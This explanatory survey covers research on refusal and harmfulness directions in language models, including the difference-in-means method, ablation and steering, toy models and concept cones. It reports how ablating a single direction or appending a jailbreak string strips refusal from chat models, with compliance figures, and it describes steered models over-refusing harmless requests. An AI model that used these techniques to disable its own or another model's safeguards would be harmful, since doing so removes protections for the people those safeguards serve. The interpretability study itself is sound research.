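# Low-dimensional internal representations of harmfulness and refusal in language models

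## Directions in a model's activations, and two readings of the evidence

Chat models, such as the language models behind ChatGPT and Claude, refuse many harmful requests and usually won't give instructions for making a bomb. Researchers have studied what happens inside a model when it refuses since 2024, and in many open models they can switch refusal off or on by changing the model's internal activity along a single direction, in a space with thousands of dimensions. Later experiments partly separated the activity that represents harm from the activity that produces refusal, and both seemed to occupy few dimensions.

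How to interpret the small number of dimensions is unsettled. A model may sort very different dangers into a few abstract categories and act on the category. Alternatively, the finding may reflect only the choice between answering a request and declining it, which needs few dimensions regardless of how the model makes it.

### How a chat model learns to refuse

A chat model starts as a base model, a network trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. Developers then train it on conversations. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example replies, some of them refusals. In preference training, it learns to favour the better of two replies, and in reinforcement learning, it learns from a grader's scores of its own replies.

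Refusal is a small part of this training. In *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of fully open models from the Allen Institute for AI, safety datasets supplied 89,642 of the 2,268,468 prompts in the supervised stage of the 7-billion-parameter "Think" model, about 4%. They supplied 11,881 of 200,000 in the preference stage, and the reinforcement learning data had no safety category. The effect is still large. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), the rate of unsafe answers on SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests, was 39.0% for the Olmo 3 base model, 8.9% after the supervised stage of Think and 7.6% for the finished model. Training can also cause over-refusal, where a model declines a harmless request.

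*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how this training taught OpenAI's earlier models either to comply fully or to refuse outright, depending on the apparent intent of the prompt. The paper compares two requests for the same figures on igniting a pyrotechnic compound from a distance. OpenAI's o3 model answered the one phrased as a technical calculation and refused the one that began by asking how to light the compound. After the single-direction result of 2024, OpenAI moved to a graded scheme with GPT-5. The reward is a safety score multiplied by a helpfulness score, each between 0 and 1, so a partial answer that stays within the rules can earn more than a bare refusal.

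### The residual stream and the linear representation hypothesis

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass each token through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the layers as communicating through a residual stream, a vector of numbers for each token that can have tens of thousands of dimensions in large models. Each layer reads from this vector and adds its result back, so the stream at any point is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything earlier layers have written. A layer's contribution stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it. No coordinate has a privileged meaning, because rotating the space, along with the matrices that read from and write to it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Researchers therefore look for directions, which are unit vectors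 (arrows of length 1) that can point anywhere in the space.

The linear representation hypothesis holds that such directions stand for concepts. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) formalizes this by giving each concept in the input its own vector and defining the activation as their sum, $h = c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_n$. The strength of a concept is then how far the activation extends along its direction. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of the Matterhorn, whose activation would extend far along the directions for tallness, symmetry, pyramid and peak.

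One reason to expect features to be directions is that much of a transformer's arithmetic is linear, so a later layer can easily pick up a feature that lies along a line. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) gives this argument but also concludes that the strong form of the hypothesis, that every feature is a direction, is almost certainly false. Days of the week, for instance, lie on a circle in some models. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) point out that the weak form, that some features are directions, can't be refuted, since any counterexample can count as one of the other features. They recommend stating the claim for one feature at a time and specifying the model, layer and set of inputs. By this standard, the claim that harmfulness is a direction is incomplete without those details.

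Results can also depend on where in the text experimenters read the activations. Chat software wraps each request in a fixed template before the model sees it. Experimenters usually read activations at either the instruction token, which is the last token of the user's request, or the template token, which is the last token of the template before the reply begins.

### Finding a direction, reading it and changing it

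The methods are simple enough to work through by hand. The example below uses invented activations for four requests to a model whose residual stream has only two dimensions.

| Request | Activation | Extent along $r$ | After ablating $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb instructions | (6, 5) | 7.8 | (−0.24, 0.32) |
| Phishing email | (4, 3) | 5.0 | (0, 0) |
| List of books | (2, 0) | 1.6 | (0.72, −0.96) |
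| Essay on education | (0, 2) | 1.2 | (−0.96, 1.28) |

The activations for the two harmful requests average (5, 4), and those for the two harmless ones average (1, 1). Subtracting the second average from the first gives the difference-in-means, (4, 3), which has length 5. Dividing by that length gives the direction $r$ = (0.8, 0.6). We find how far an activation extends along $r$ by multiplying matching coordinates and adding the products. For the bomb request, this gives 6 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.6 = 7.8.

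This method returns exactly one direction whatever the data look like, so getting one is not evidence that harm is one-dimensional. It also picks up any other difference between the two groups, such as topic or tone. Such correlations are hard to remove. In *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023) construct a toy language in which one axis encodes the verb and the other encodes number (singular or plural), but "walk" occurs only in the plural and "go" only in the singular. Erasing the number axis removes the right thing, but number can still be inferred from the verb axis. A projection that removes all trace of number would have to delete both axes.

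A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to detect a property from the activations. In the example, the rule "harmful if the two coordinates sum to more than 4" classifies all four requests correctly. Researchers often score a probe by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random harmful example above a random harmless one. Here all four harmful–harmless pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 1. If the essay request had scored between the two harmful requests, one of the four pairs would be in the wrong order and the AUROC would be 0.75. Random guessing gives 0.5.

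A probe can detect a feature accurately without pointing along the vector that the model writes for it. Suppose "cat" adds (1, 0) to an activation and "happy" adds (0.6, 0.8). A probe with weights (1, −0.75) returns 1 for "cat" and 0 for "happy", though it points along neither vector. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) works out the general case. A probe's accuracy also depends on which property it is trained to detect. Lee and colleagues recount that, in a small model trained on records of the board game Othello, linear probes for black and white stones reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "my stone" and "your stone" reached 99%.

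Nor does a successful probe establish that the model uses what the probe reads. For that, researchers intervene. Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activations. Adding 5$r$, or (4, 3), to the book request moves it to (6, 3), with an extent of 6.6 along $r$, well inside the harmful range; if the model now refuses to list books, the direction can produce refusal. Ablation removes the component along $r$ altogether,

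$$x' = x - (x \cdot r)\,r,$$

which leaves every request in the table with an extent of zero. If the model then stops refusing, refusal depended on the direction. Ablation differs from steering backwards: subtracting 5$r$ from the book request would give an extent of −3.4, a value far from any of the four originals. Andy Arditi, who first found that ablating one direction bypasses refusal, offered a tentative reason to prefer ablation here. Sentiment seems to run along a scale in both directions, whereas refusal looks more like something that is either on or off.

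A refusal direction is a direction that reduces refusal when ablated and produces refusal when added. The name describes these effects and doesn't specify what the direction represents. A harmfulness direction is one that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, usually at the instruction token.

Researchers compare two directions using cosine similarity, which for unit vectors is the same multiply-and-add sum. It runs from 1 (identical) through 0 (at right angles) to −1 (opposite). The probe above points along (0.71, 0.71), and its similarity with $r$ is 0.99; the similarity of $r$ with (−0.6, 0.8) is 0. In a large space, unlike in two dimensions, almost any two unrelated directions are nearly at right angles. In 4,000 dimensions, a random pair typically has a similarity of about 0.016 in absolute value. A value near zero is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned to keep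 two concepts apart. A value of 0.3 is far above chance, even though it sounds low.

The rank of a set of vectors is the number of independent directions they span. The vectors (4, 3), (8, 6) and (−4, −3) all lie on one line and have rank 1, and adding (0, 2) to the set raises the rank to 2. Real activations are noisy and nearly always have full rank, so researchers report an effective rank, the smallest number of directions that accounts for a stated share of the energy (the sum of squared lengths). The vectors (5, 0) and (0, 1) have rank 2, but the first axis accounts for 25 of the 26 units of energy, or 96%, so their effective rank at a 95% threshold is 1.

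Another tool, the sparse autoencoder, is a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features drawn from a large learned dictionary. It might rewrite (6, 5) as 5 × (0.8, 0.6) + 2 × (1, 1), with a coefficient of zero for every other feature. Researchers then inspect which texts make each feature active. This method doesn't require a prepared contrast between harmful and harmless prompts.

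### Inputs, judgment and output

"Low-dimensional" can describe three different things in a model that refuses requests. The first is the model's representation of its inputs. A model that can discuss fraud, nerve agents and stalking must represent them differently somewhere. The second is the model's assessment of a request, which might be a single quantity such as "harmful" or a separate signal for each subject. The third is the output, where the choice between refusing and answering needs only one dimension.

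A model's refusal can be low-dimensional even if its judgment of harmfulness has many dimensions. Suppose a building's smoke detector, gas sensor and flood sensor are all wired to the same bell. Cutting the bell's wire silences every alarm, and running a current through it rings the bell even when there is no danger, but neither test shows whether the sensors have anything in common. Ablating and steering a refusal direction have the same limitation unless the experimenter can show that the direction lies upstream of the decision.

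Models that behave similarly can also differ internally. *DANGERLENS* (2026) compares giving a raw model safety training straight away with exposing the same model to harmful examples first and then giving it the same safety training. The resulting models could give similarly safe responses but differ in how accessible hazardous concepts were in their activations.

### The compression claim and the output claim

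The compression claim is that models map many safety-relevant situations onto a few abstract categories, and that these categories guide behaviour. The output claim is that the findings show only that the choice between refusing and answering is simple. Neither label is standard, but both ideas appear in *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, the post in which Arditi and colleagues announced their result in 2024. They suggested that many particular harmful instructions converge on one intermediate feature, a bottleneck through which refusals pass. In a footnote they likened it to an "action" feature, which sets off a behaviour lasting many tokens. They did not commit to what the direction represents, writing that it might be harm or danger, or nothing that a person could interpret.

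The compression view is supported by the fact that a network that has learned what forgery, poisoning and blackmail have in common can attach one response to all of them, so a few percent of the training data may be enough to teach that response. The output view is supported by how developers train refusal, because training a model to either refuse or comply rewards a single internal control for choosing between the two. Even in a base model, the start of a reply can strongly affect the rest. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026), an Olmo 3 base model with no chat training received unsafe prompts along with the opening words of its reply. When the opening was "I'm sorry", only seven replies failed to refuse, and a classifier judged none of the seven harmful. When it was "How", the classifier judged 89% of the non-refusing replies harmful. A direction that only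 makes an apology likely could therefore control refusal without containing any judgment about the request. The two views could also both be partly right, with some kinds of harm sharing a category and others being detected separately.

The difference matters because no developer can train a model on every situation it will meet. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out the values the company wants its models to have, contrasts clear rules with cultivated judgment. In announcing it, Anthropic argued that models must apply broad principles to act well in novel situations. If the compression claim is right, a model taught the right response to a category should extend it to unforeseen members of that category. But an attacker who hides one signal would then hide every kind of harm at once. If only the output is simple, a model could refuse every harmful request in its tests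 and still have no internal signal for a danger its trainers never thought of.

The compression claim makes four predictions that the output claim does not.

(a) Different kinds of harm share a representation before the model plans its reply. Under the output claim, requests about fraud and explosives could have separate representations until the model picks a reply. This can be tested by computing a separate direction for each kind of harm, at the instruction token or in early layers, and comparing the directions.

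(b) The representation persists across changes of wording, language and setting. An abstract category of danger should be active when the same danger appears in a polite paraphrase, in Swahili, or in a task where the model operates software, while a detector of alarming words would miss some of these cases.

(c) The model's behaviour causally depends on it. Both claims predict that refusal depends on a refusal direction. Compression also requires that changing the shared representation of harm changes what the model does next. A probe alone, however accurate, cannot establish causal dependence.

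(d) It extends to kinds of harm that the researchers did not sample. A direction computed from fraud and weapons requests should also pick out other harms, such as privacy violations. Testing it on new examples of fraud provides much weaker evidence, because a separate fraud detector would pass that test too.

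## One direction that controls refusal in thirteen chat models

Most later work on refusal directions starts from a result that Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) published in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. According to their preview post, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, they first looked for the individual components that produce refusal but got only a rough outline. They then hypothesized that refusal depends on a single intermediate feature. If so, erasing the feature should stop refusals, and inserting it should make the model refuse harmless requests.

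One of the supervisors later wrote that the paper hadn't seemed a big deal at the time, because researchers already assumed that most concepts were represented as single directions. When the supervisor wrote this, the paper had more than 400 citations, and about 5,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face were named after a variant of the technique.

### How the researchers chose the vector

The experiment covered 13 open chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Some developers had aligned their models with supervised fine-tuning and others with preference training, so the result doesn't depend on one training method.

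For each model, the researchers collected activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. The harmful ones came from existing collections built to test safety training, and included requests for a phishing scam, a computer virus and a guide to cheating in online exams. The harmless ones came from Alpaca, a general instruction set that includes items such as "Describe two benefits of going to college". The researchers then computed a difference-in-means at every layer for each template token that follows the instruction. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers and five such tokens, which gives 160 candidate vectors.

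The candidate vectors were compared on a further 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts. The selected vector was the one whose ablation most reduced the probability of the words that usually open a refusal, subject to three conditions. Adding the vector had to make the model likely to refuse harmless prompts. Ablating it had to leave the model's predictions on harmless prompts nearly unchanged. It also had to come from outside the last fifth of the layers, where a direction might only make a word such as "I" more likely. The selected vectors came from about a quarter of the way through the network in Llama 2 70B and just over three quarters of the way through in Qwen 72B.

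The researchers therefore picked each vector for its effect on refusal. They would have rejected a vector that separated harmful from harmless requests perfectly but had no effect on refusal. They also dropped harmful requests that the model seemed likely to answer and harmless ones that it seemed likely to refuse. In the remaining prompts, harmfulness and refusal occur together, so comparing harmful with harmless requests can't show which of the two a vector represents.

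### Ablation and addition as causal tests

The researchers ablated the direction of the chosen vector $r$ at every layer and every token, so no part of the network could use it. If the model still refused, something other than this direction must have caused the refusal. For the addition test, they added $r$ at its original length, $x' = x + r$, only at the layer it came from. Since $r$ is the harmful average minus the harmless average, adding it moves an average harmless activation onto the harmful average. If the model then refuses a harmless request, the shift along $r$ caused the refusal, because the request hasn't changed.

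The ablation test used the 100 harmful requests of JailbreakBench, which cover ten categories, including malware, fraud, harassment and privacy. The researchers scored each reply for refusal and for safety. A reply counted as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI", and a separate model, Llama Guard 2, judged whether the content was safe. The two scores don't always match. After the intervention, Gemma 7B answered a request for a bomb tutorial with a recipe based on baking soda, citric acid and Epsom salt, which is neither a refusal nor dangerous. Qwen 72B opened one reply with a stock refusal and then outlined the requested break-in.

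The unmodified models refused nearly all the harmful requests, and ablating the direction lowered refusal in all 13. In Llama 3 8B, the share of refusals fell from 0.95 to 0.01 and the share of safe replies from 0.97 to 0.15. In tests on 100 harmless requests from Alpaca, adding the vector made models refuse requests that they normally answer. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

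Ablating a single direction left Llama 3 8B refusing only one request in a hundred, so one direction is enough to control refusal across many kinds of request. If the model had unrelated refusal mechanisms for fraud and malware, ablating one direction should have left some of them intact.

The direction controlled refusal less completely in Llama 2. The researchers tested permanently edited models, which behave exactly as they would under ablation, on HarmBench, a set of 159 harmful requests. The edited Llama 2 7B complied with 22.6% of the requests when given its developer's default system prompt (standing instructions that precede the conversation) and 79.9% without it. For Llama 2 70B, the figures were 4.4% and 62.9%. The Llama 2 prompt includes instructions to avoid harmful content, but when the researchers gave the same prompt to an edited Qwen 7B, compliance fell only from 79.2% to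 75.5%. Since the edited Llama 2 models had no activity along the direction, the system prompt must have reduced their compliance in some other way.

### Side effects on other tests

If the edit damaged the models generally, a fall in refusals would be weak evidence about how refusal works, so the researchers compared the edited models with the originals on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. The average loss was below 1%, and most differences were within noise. Qwen 7B was an exception. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 48.1 to 41.8.

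All 13 edited models lost between 1.0 and 5.9 points of accuracy on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. One question asks why the government lies about the "truth" that UFOs are alien ships. The original Llama 3 8B's answer disputed the premise, while the edited model's answer suggested reasons for the lie. Arditi and colleagues point out that the test covers conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, which are close to the topics that models refuse. But correcting a false premise is different from declining a request, so the loss suggests that the direction also has some influence on related behaviour. The researchers didn't test what that influence is.

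### Harm, danger or the opening of an apology

As in the preview post, the authors leave open whether the direction represents "harm", "danger" or something harder to interpret. They regard the paper as an existence proof more than a careful study of how best to extract such a direction. They also warn that their method relies on heuristics and that the result might not hold for larger models or for the proprietary models current at the time.

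Some of their further experiments suggest that the refusal direction carries information about the request. In four base models, activations on harmful instructions had high cosine similarity with the corresponding chat model's refusal direction, while activations on harmless instructions had low similarity. They assumed that base models do not refuse, and concluded that safety training repurposes an existing representation. But the base models could also be representing the topic or tone of the prompts. The similarity between base and chat models may also vary from model to model. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, computed a refusal direction in the base version of OLMo-3 and found a cosine similarity of only 0.155 with the direction in the finished model.

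Other evidence places the direction closer to the output. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) used the matrix that converts a model's final activations into word scores to see which words the refusal direction favours. In small models these were typical openings of a refusal, such as "As" in Qwen3, "Regret" and "Alas" in Gemma, and "I" in Llama. But in Llama 3 8B the direction must do more than make such openings likely, because after Arditi and colleagues' edit had removed refusals, the model still said "I cannot provide instructions on how to make a bomb" when asked to.

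With the vector added, Gemma 7B declined to list present continuous verbs on the grounds that this would be illegal and unethical. The wording of such artificial refusals doesn't show whether the vector makes the request register as harmful. The vector might only make the reply start as a refusal, which then needs a reason, and harm is the usual one.

The authors also studied a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. They appended a string of near-gibberish to 128 harmful requests to Qwen 1.8B. Activity along the refusal direction dropped to about the level seen with harmless requests, whereas a random string of the same length had little effect. The eight attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that contributed most to this activity had shifted their attention from the request to the string. The string may have kept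 the model from recognising the harm, or it may have broken the link between recognising harm and refusing. Earlier work they cite favours the second explanation, because it found that such strings barely changed activity along a harmfulness direction in another model. The experiment tested only one jailbreak string on one small model.

There is also a mathematical reason why adding the vector can't reveal its meaning. In 2023, Nora Belrose of EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, proved that adding the difference-in-means for a two-way label raises every linear score that predicts the label better than a constant guess does. A model might have separate linear scores for "harmful", "dangerous", "illegal" and "should refuse", all of which help to predict whether a prompt came from the harmful set. Adding $r$ increases all four. This is useful for changing a model's behaviour without knowing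 which concept it uses, but a successful addition can't identify that concept.

### A toy model with three kinds of harm

Both tests can succeed in a model that has no general concept of harm. Suppose the residual stream has four dimensions. Axis 1 represents weapons, axis 2 fraud, axis 3 stalking and axis 4 refusal. Each kind of harm has its own detector, which also writes a 1 on the refusal axis. The model refuses whenever its activation on that axis is above one half. Harmless requests are at zero on all four axes.

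The harmful average is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 1) and the harmless average is (0, 0, 0, 0), so

$$r = \left(\tfrac13, \tfrac13, \tfrac13, 1\right).$$

To ablate $r$ from a weapons request, we first find how many copies of $r$ the request's activation, (1, 0, 0, 1), contains. The dot product of the activation with $r$ is 1/3 + 1 = 4/3, and the dot product of $r$ with itself is 1/9 + 1/9 + 1/9 + 1 = 4/3. Dividing the first by the second gives one copy, and subtracting it leaves (2/3, −1/3, −1/3, 0).

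| Request | Activation | After ablating $r$ | Refuses after ablation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | (1, 0, 0, 1) | (2/3, −1/3, −1/3, 0) | No |
| Fraud | (0, 1, 0, 1) | (−1/3, 2/3, −1/3, 0) | No |
| Stalking | (0, 0, 1, 1) | (−1/3, −1/3, 2/3, 0) | No |
| Harmless | (0, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 0) | No |

The ablation removes refusal, but the three kinds of harm are as easy to tell apart as before, because the distance between any two of them is still √2. In the other test, adding $r$ to a harmless request gives (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 1), and the model refuses.

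A second model, unlike the first, compresses harm into a single axis. Its other axis is for refusal, so every harmful request is at (1, 1) and every harmless one is at (0, 0). Here $r$ is (1, 1). Ablating it moves the harmful requests to (0, 0), and adding it moves the harmless ones to (1, 1). The refusal rates in both tests match those of the first model, although harm has three dimensions in the first model and one in the second.

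Neither test measures how many separate signals feed into refusal. The toy model could represent three hundred kinds of harm, each on its own axis, and still pass both tests.

A more varied set of prompts doesn't help. With $k$ equally common kinds of harm, each harm coordinate of $r$ shrinks to $1/k$ while the refusal coordinate stays at 1. The cosine similarity between $r$ and the pure refusal axis is then

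$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + 1/k}},$$

or 0.87 for three kinds and 0.95 for ten. One might expect that averaging over many harms would bring out what they have in common as harms. In this model the only thing they have in common is the response, so that is what the average brings out.

Testing the vector on a new kind of harm doesn't help either, if the only measurement is whether the model refuses. Suppose the toy model has a fifth axis for forgery, which played no part in computing $r$. A forgery request is at (0, 0, 0, 1, 1), and ablating $r$ lowers its refusal coordinate from 1 to 1/4. The model stops refusing, even though its forgery detector is entirely separate from the other three. Tests across languages have the same limitation. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) reasoned that if the direction encodes safety concepts independently of language, a vector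 from one language should change behaviour in others. But a vector that transfers doesn't show that the direction encodes such concepts, because a model could detect harm separately in each language and still use one refusal axis for all of them.

The toy model shows only that this arrangement is possible. Real networks have many layers, and ablating a direction at all of them could also erase part of a harm signal before it affects the response. But when Reblitz-Richardson ablated the refusal direction in OLMo-3, refusal fell from 0.25 to zero, while performance on moral judgments hardly changed (0.73 against 0.75) and a probe still identified moral content perfectly.

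### Why a contrast of two groups returns one vector

A difference-in-means is always a single vector, and an appendix to *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) explains why in terms of rank. For two classes, the matrix relating activations to labels has columns $-\delta$ and $\delta$, where $\delta$ is the difference-in-means. One column is the negative of the other, so the matrix has rank 1. With more classes, the rank can be higher.

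In the toy model, subtracting the average for harmless requests from the averages for weapons, fraud and stalking requests gives (1, 0, 0, 1), (0, 1, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 1, 1). These differences are linearly independent, so their rank is 3. In the compressed model, all three differences are (1, 1), so the rank is 1. Comparing the four groups therefore distinguishes the two models, which a single comparison of harmful and harmless requests can't do.

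EleutherAI researchers had shown in earlier work that, for two groups, removing the difference-in-means also erases everything a linear probe could use to tell them apart. This implies little about the number of dimensions, as the table above illustrates. After ablation, the three harmful activations average (0, 0, 0, 0), the same as the harmless one, so no linear probe can separate the harmful group as a whole. However, a probe that uses only axis 1 can still identify every weapons request.

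The preview post also argued for a single dimension using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of activations varies most. The first component alone separated harmful from harmless prompts, and after a certain layer it matched the difference-in-means direction. *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* called the findings "strong evidence" that refusal is a one-dimensional subspace.

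The toy model shows the same pattern. Suppose that half the prompts are harmless and the rest are divided equally among the three harms. The variance along $r$ is 1/3, and the variance along each of the two directions that distinguish the kinds of harm is 1/6. The first principal component is therefore $r$, and it separates harmful from harmless prompts perfectly. When an experimenter collects two very different groups of prompts, the difference between the groups will often be the largest source of variation, whatever the structure within each group.

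### A control and a representation

Showing that a model represents a concept takes more evidence than a successful intervention. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses refusal as its worked example. If changing an activation changes the refusal rate, a researcher can conclude that intervening there affects refusal under the tested conditions, but not that this is *the* refusal mechanism or that the effect will extend to new jailbreaks. The paper describes a steering vector as a "control handle". Showing that it is also a variable the model computes with would require further evidence, such as transfer to other kinds of data and a specific effect on the concept in question.

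Other vectors may work too. In the toy model, the pure refusal axis (0, 0, 0, 1) passes both tests as well as $r$ does, yet it contains no information about harm. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue more generally, in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, that if a direction has no effect on later layers, adding any amount of it to a steering vector leaves the output unchanged (to a first approximation), so infinitely many vectors have the same effect. They tested this on five traits, including politeness and truthfulness but not refusal, by adding random perpendicular vectors to the steering vectors. The average change in behaviour was negligible in both models. The algebra is more convincing than the experiment, because two vectors also look equivalent when neither has much effect.

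Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found that an edit can succeed in the wrong place. They optimized an edit at 16 of a model's 1,024 attention heads, chosen because a probe had linked them to truthfulness, and it improved truthfulness about as much as fine-tuning the whole model. The same procedure worked equally well at 16 random heads. This counts less against Arditi and colleagues' result, because they added or subtracted a simple average and trained nothing. With such simple edits, Wang and Veitch found that the probe's heads did much better than random ones. But Arditi and colleagues searched many candidates for the vector with the strongest effect, so its success shows that a good control exists and is weaker evidence that the model has a natural variable at that spot.

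It is also unclear whether one direction captures all of refusal. Later searches found several directions that affect it, and *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found distinct directions for different kinds of refusal. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) found that in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B, the best single direction captured between 73.5% and 79.7% of a set of directions for refusing harmful requests.

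## Searches that find more than one refusal direction

Arditi and colleagues subtracted one average from another, so their method could return only one vector for each layer and token. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025), Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues searched instead for any vector with the right effects. They found many, some at right angles to one another.

### A search with three objectives

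The search starts from a random vector $r$ and leaves the model's weights alone. Gradient descent then adjusts the vector in small steps to lower the score

$$L = L_{\text{ablation}} + 0.2\,L_{\text{addition}} + L_{\text{retain}}.$$

The ablation term is low when ablating $r$ makes the model give a target answer to a harmful request. The addition term is low when adding $r$ at one layer makes the model give a target refusal to a harmless request. The retain term is low when ablating $r$ barely changes the model's word predictions on harmless requests. Arditi and colleagues chose among their candidates by similar criteria, so the main change is that the search can reach any direction in the space.

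The researchers ran the search on seven chat models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Ablating the optimized vectors reduced refusal about as much as ablating the difference-in-means did, with smaller side effects. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating the difference-in-means lowered the TruthfulQA score by 8.0 points, compared with 4.4 for the optimized vector. Across the models, the drop was 40% smaller on average with the optimized vectors. Part of the TruthfulQA loss that Arditi and colleagues reported may therefore come from the vector they used rather than from removing refusal.

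Wollschläger and colleagues used the model's own replies as targets for the search, ablating the difference-in-means direction to get answers and adding it to get refusals. The search therefore rewards every vector for reproducing the effects of that direction, and they acknowledge that this may keep it from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

### Concept cones

The researchers then looked for whole regions of refusal directions. They took $N$ unit vectors $b_1, \dots, b_N$ at right angles to one another and considered every combination

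$$\lambda_1 b_1 + \lambda_2 b_2 + \dots + \lambda_N b_N, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0,$$

apart from zero. With two vectors, this region is the quarter of a plane that lies between them. With three, it is shaped like the corner of a room. It is a concept cone if every direction inside it controls refusal. The weights can't be negative, because subtracting one refusal direction could cancel the effect of adding another. To find a cone, the search applies the three-part score both to the vectors at its edges and to random directions inside it, then restores the right angles after each step.

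To test each cone, the researchers sampled 256 directions from it and ablated them one at a time. They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, but the weakest directions in a cone became less effective as the number of dimensions rose. In Gemma 2 2B, their effectiveness dropped sharply at five dimensions. Larger Qwen2.5 models supported cones with more dimensions than smaller ones did. The researchers suggest that this is because larger models have larger residual streams, with 5,120 dimensions in the 14B model and 1,536 in the 1.5B model. Producing refusal was easier than removing it. In the Qwen models, nearly all the sampled directions made the model refuse harmless requests when added.

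A five-dimensional cone doesn't imply five refusal mechanisms. The toy model from the previous section refuses when its activation on a single refusal axis is above one half. If we add a second axis that has no function, a harmful request is at (1, 0) and a harmless one is at (0, 0). The directions $b_1$ = (0.71, 0.71) and $b_2$ = (0.71, −0.71) are at right angles in this plane.

Ablating $b_1$ from the harmful request leaves (0.5, −0.5), and ablating $b_2$ leaves (0.5, 0.5). In both cases the refusal coordinate is no longer above one half, so the model stops refusing. Ablating any direction between the two lowers the refusal coordinate further, because that direction lies closer to the refusal axis. Adding $b_1$, $b_2$ or any direction between them to a harmless request gives a refusal coordinate of at least 0.71, so the model refuses. The toy model therefore has a two-dimensional concept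 cone even though it has only one refusal axis.

More generally, $N$ perpendicular directions can share the axis equally, and ablating one of them leaves a refusal coordinate of $1 - 1/N$. A model that refuses only when this coordinate is above 0.8 would have a five-dimensional cone. The size of a cone therefore depends partly on how much of the refusal signal an intervention has to remove before the model answers. This would also explain why directions weaken as a cone gains dimensions, since each has a smaller share of the axis.

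One experiment suggests that the directions are more than shares of a single axis. For each prompt, the researchers sampled several directions from Gemma 2 2B's four-dimensional cone and kept the most effective one. With few samples, this removed more refusals than using one direction and sampling the same number of replies. Different prompts therefore seem to depend on different directions, whereas $b_1$ and $b_2$ affect every request in the toy model equally. With many samples, the advantage could no longer be distinguished from random variation between replies.

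### Why directions at right angles can still interact

If $r$ and $v$ are at right angles, ablating $v$ leaves an activation's extent along $r$ unchanged:

$$r \cdot \big(x - (x \cdot v)\,v\big) = r \cdot x - (x \cdot v)(r \cdot v) = r \cdot x.$$

This holds only at the point of the ablation. Later layers read the altered activation and may write less along $r$ as a result.

Wollschläger and colleagues optimized a refusal direction at right angles to the difference-in-means direction. They ablated each direction in turn and measured how closely the activations on 128 harmful instructions aligned with the other. Ablating either one weakened alignment with the other in later layers, so the two directions partly affect the same process.

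The paper therefore proposed a stricter condition, representational independence. Two directions meet it if ablating either one leaves the cosine similarity between the activations and the other unchanged at every layer studied. With a fourth term added to penalize any such change, the search looked for directions one at a time, each independent of the difference-in-means and of all earlier ones. Several of these directions reduced refusal more than random vectors did, though later ones tended to be weaker. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating several together worked better than ablating one, and combinations of four or more outperformed the difference-in-means. Combining difference-in-means vectors from several layers brought no such gain.

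Wollschläger and colleagues conclude that several independent mechanisms produce refusal. Their results make it unlikely that the difference-in-means direction captures everything. But their condition for independence concerns how directions affect each other, and two directions that don't interact can still contribute to a single decision. In the toy model, ablating $b_1$ leaves the extent along $b_2$ unchanged at 0.71. Ablating one direction removes half of the refusal signal and ablating both removes all of it, so their effects add up even though there is only one refusal axis. Directions that respond to different requests would be better evidence for separate mechanisms.

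### What safety fine-tuning changed in Llama 3.1 8B

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, studied what safety training adds to a model. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to refuse jailbreaks, using 1,300 harmful and 1,300 harmless examples. The average harmfulness score of its replies to jailbreaks fell from 0.65 to 0.05. For each layer, they then fitted a linear map from the activations before training to those after it,

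$$x_{\text{after}} \approx W x_{\text{before}} + b.$$

If training had changed nothing, $W$ would be the identity matrix $I$, so $W - I$ describes the change. The authors used a singular value decomposition to split this matrix into perpendicular components, ordered by size, and calculated the effective rank of the change from them.

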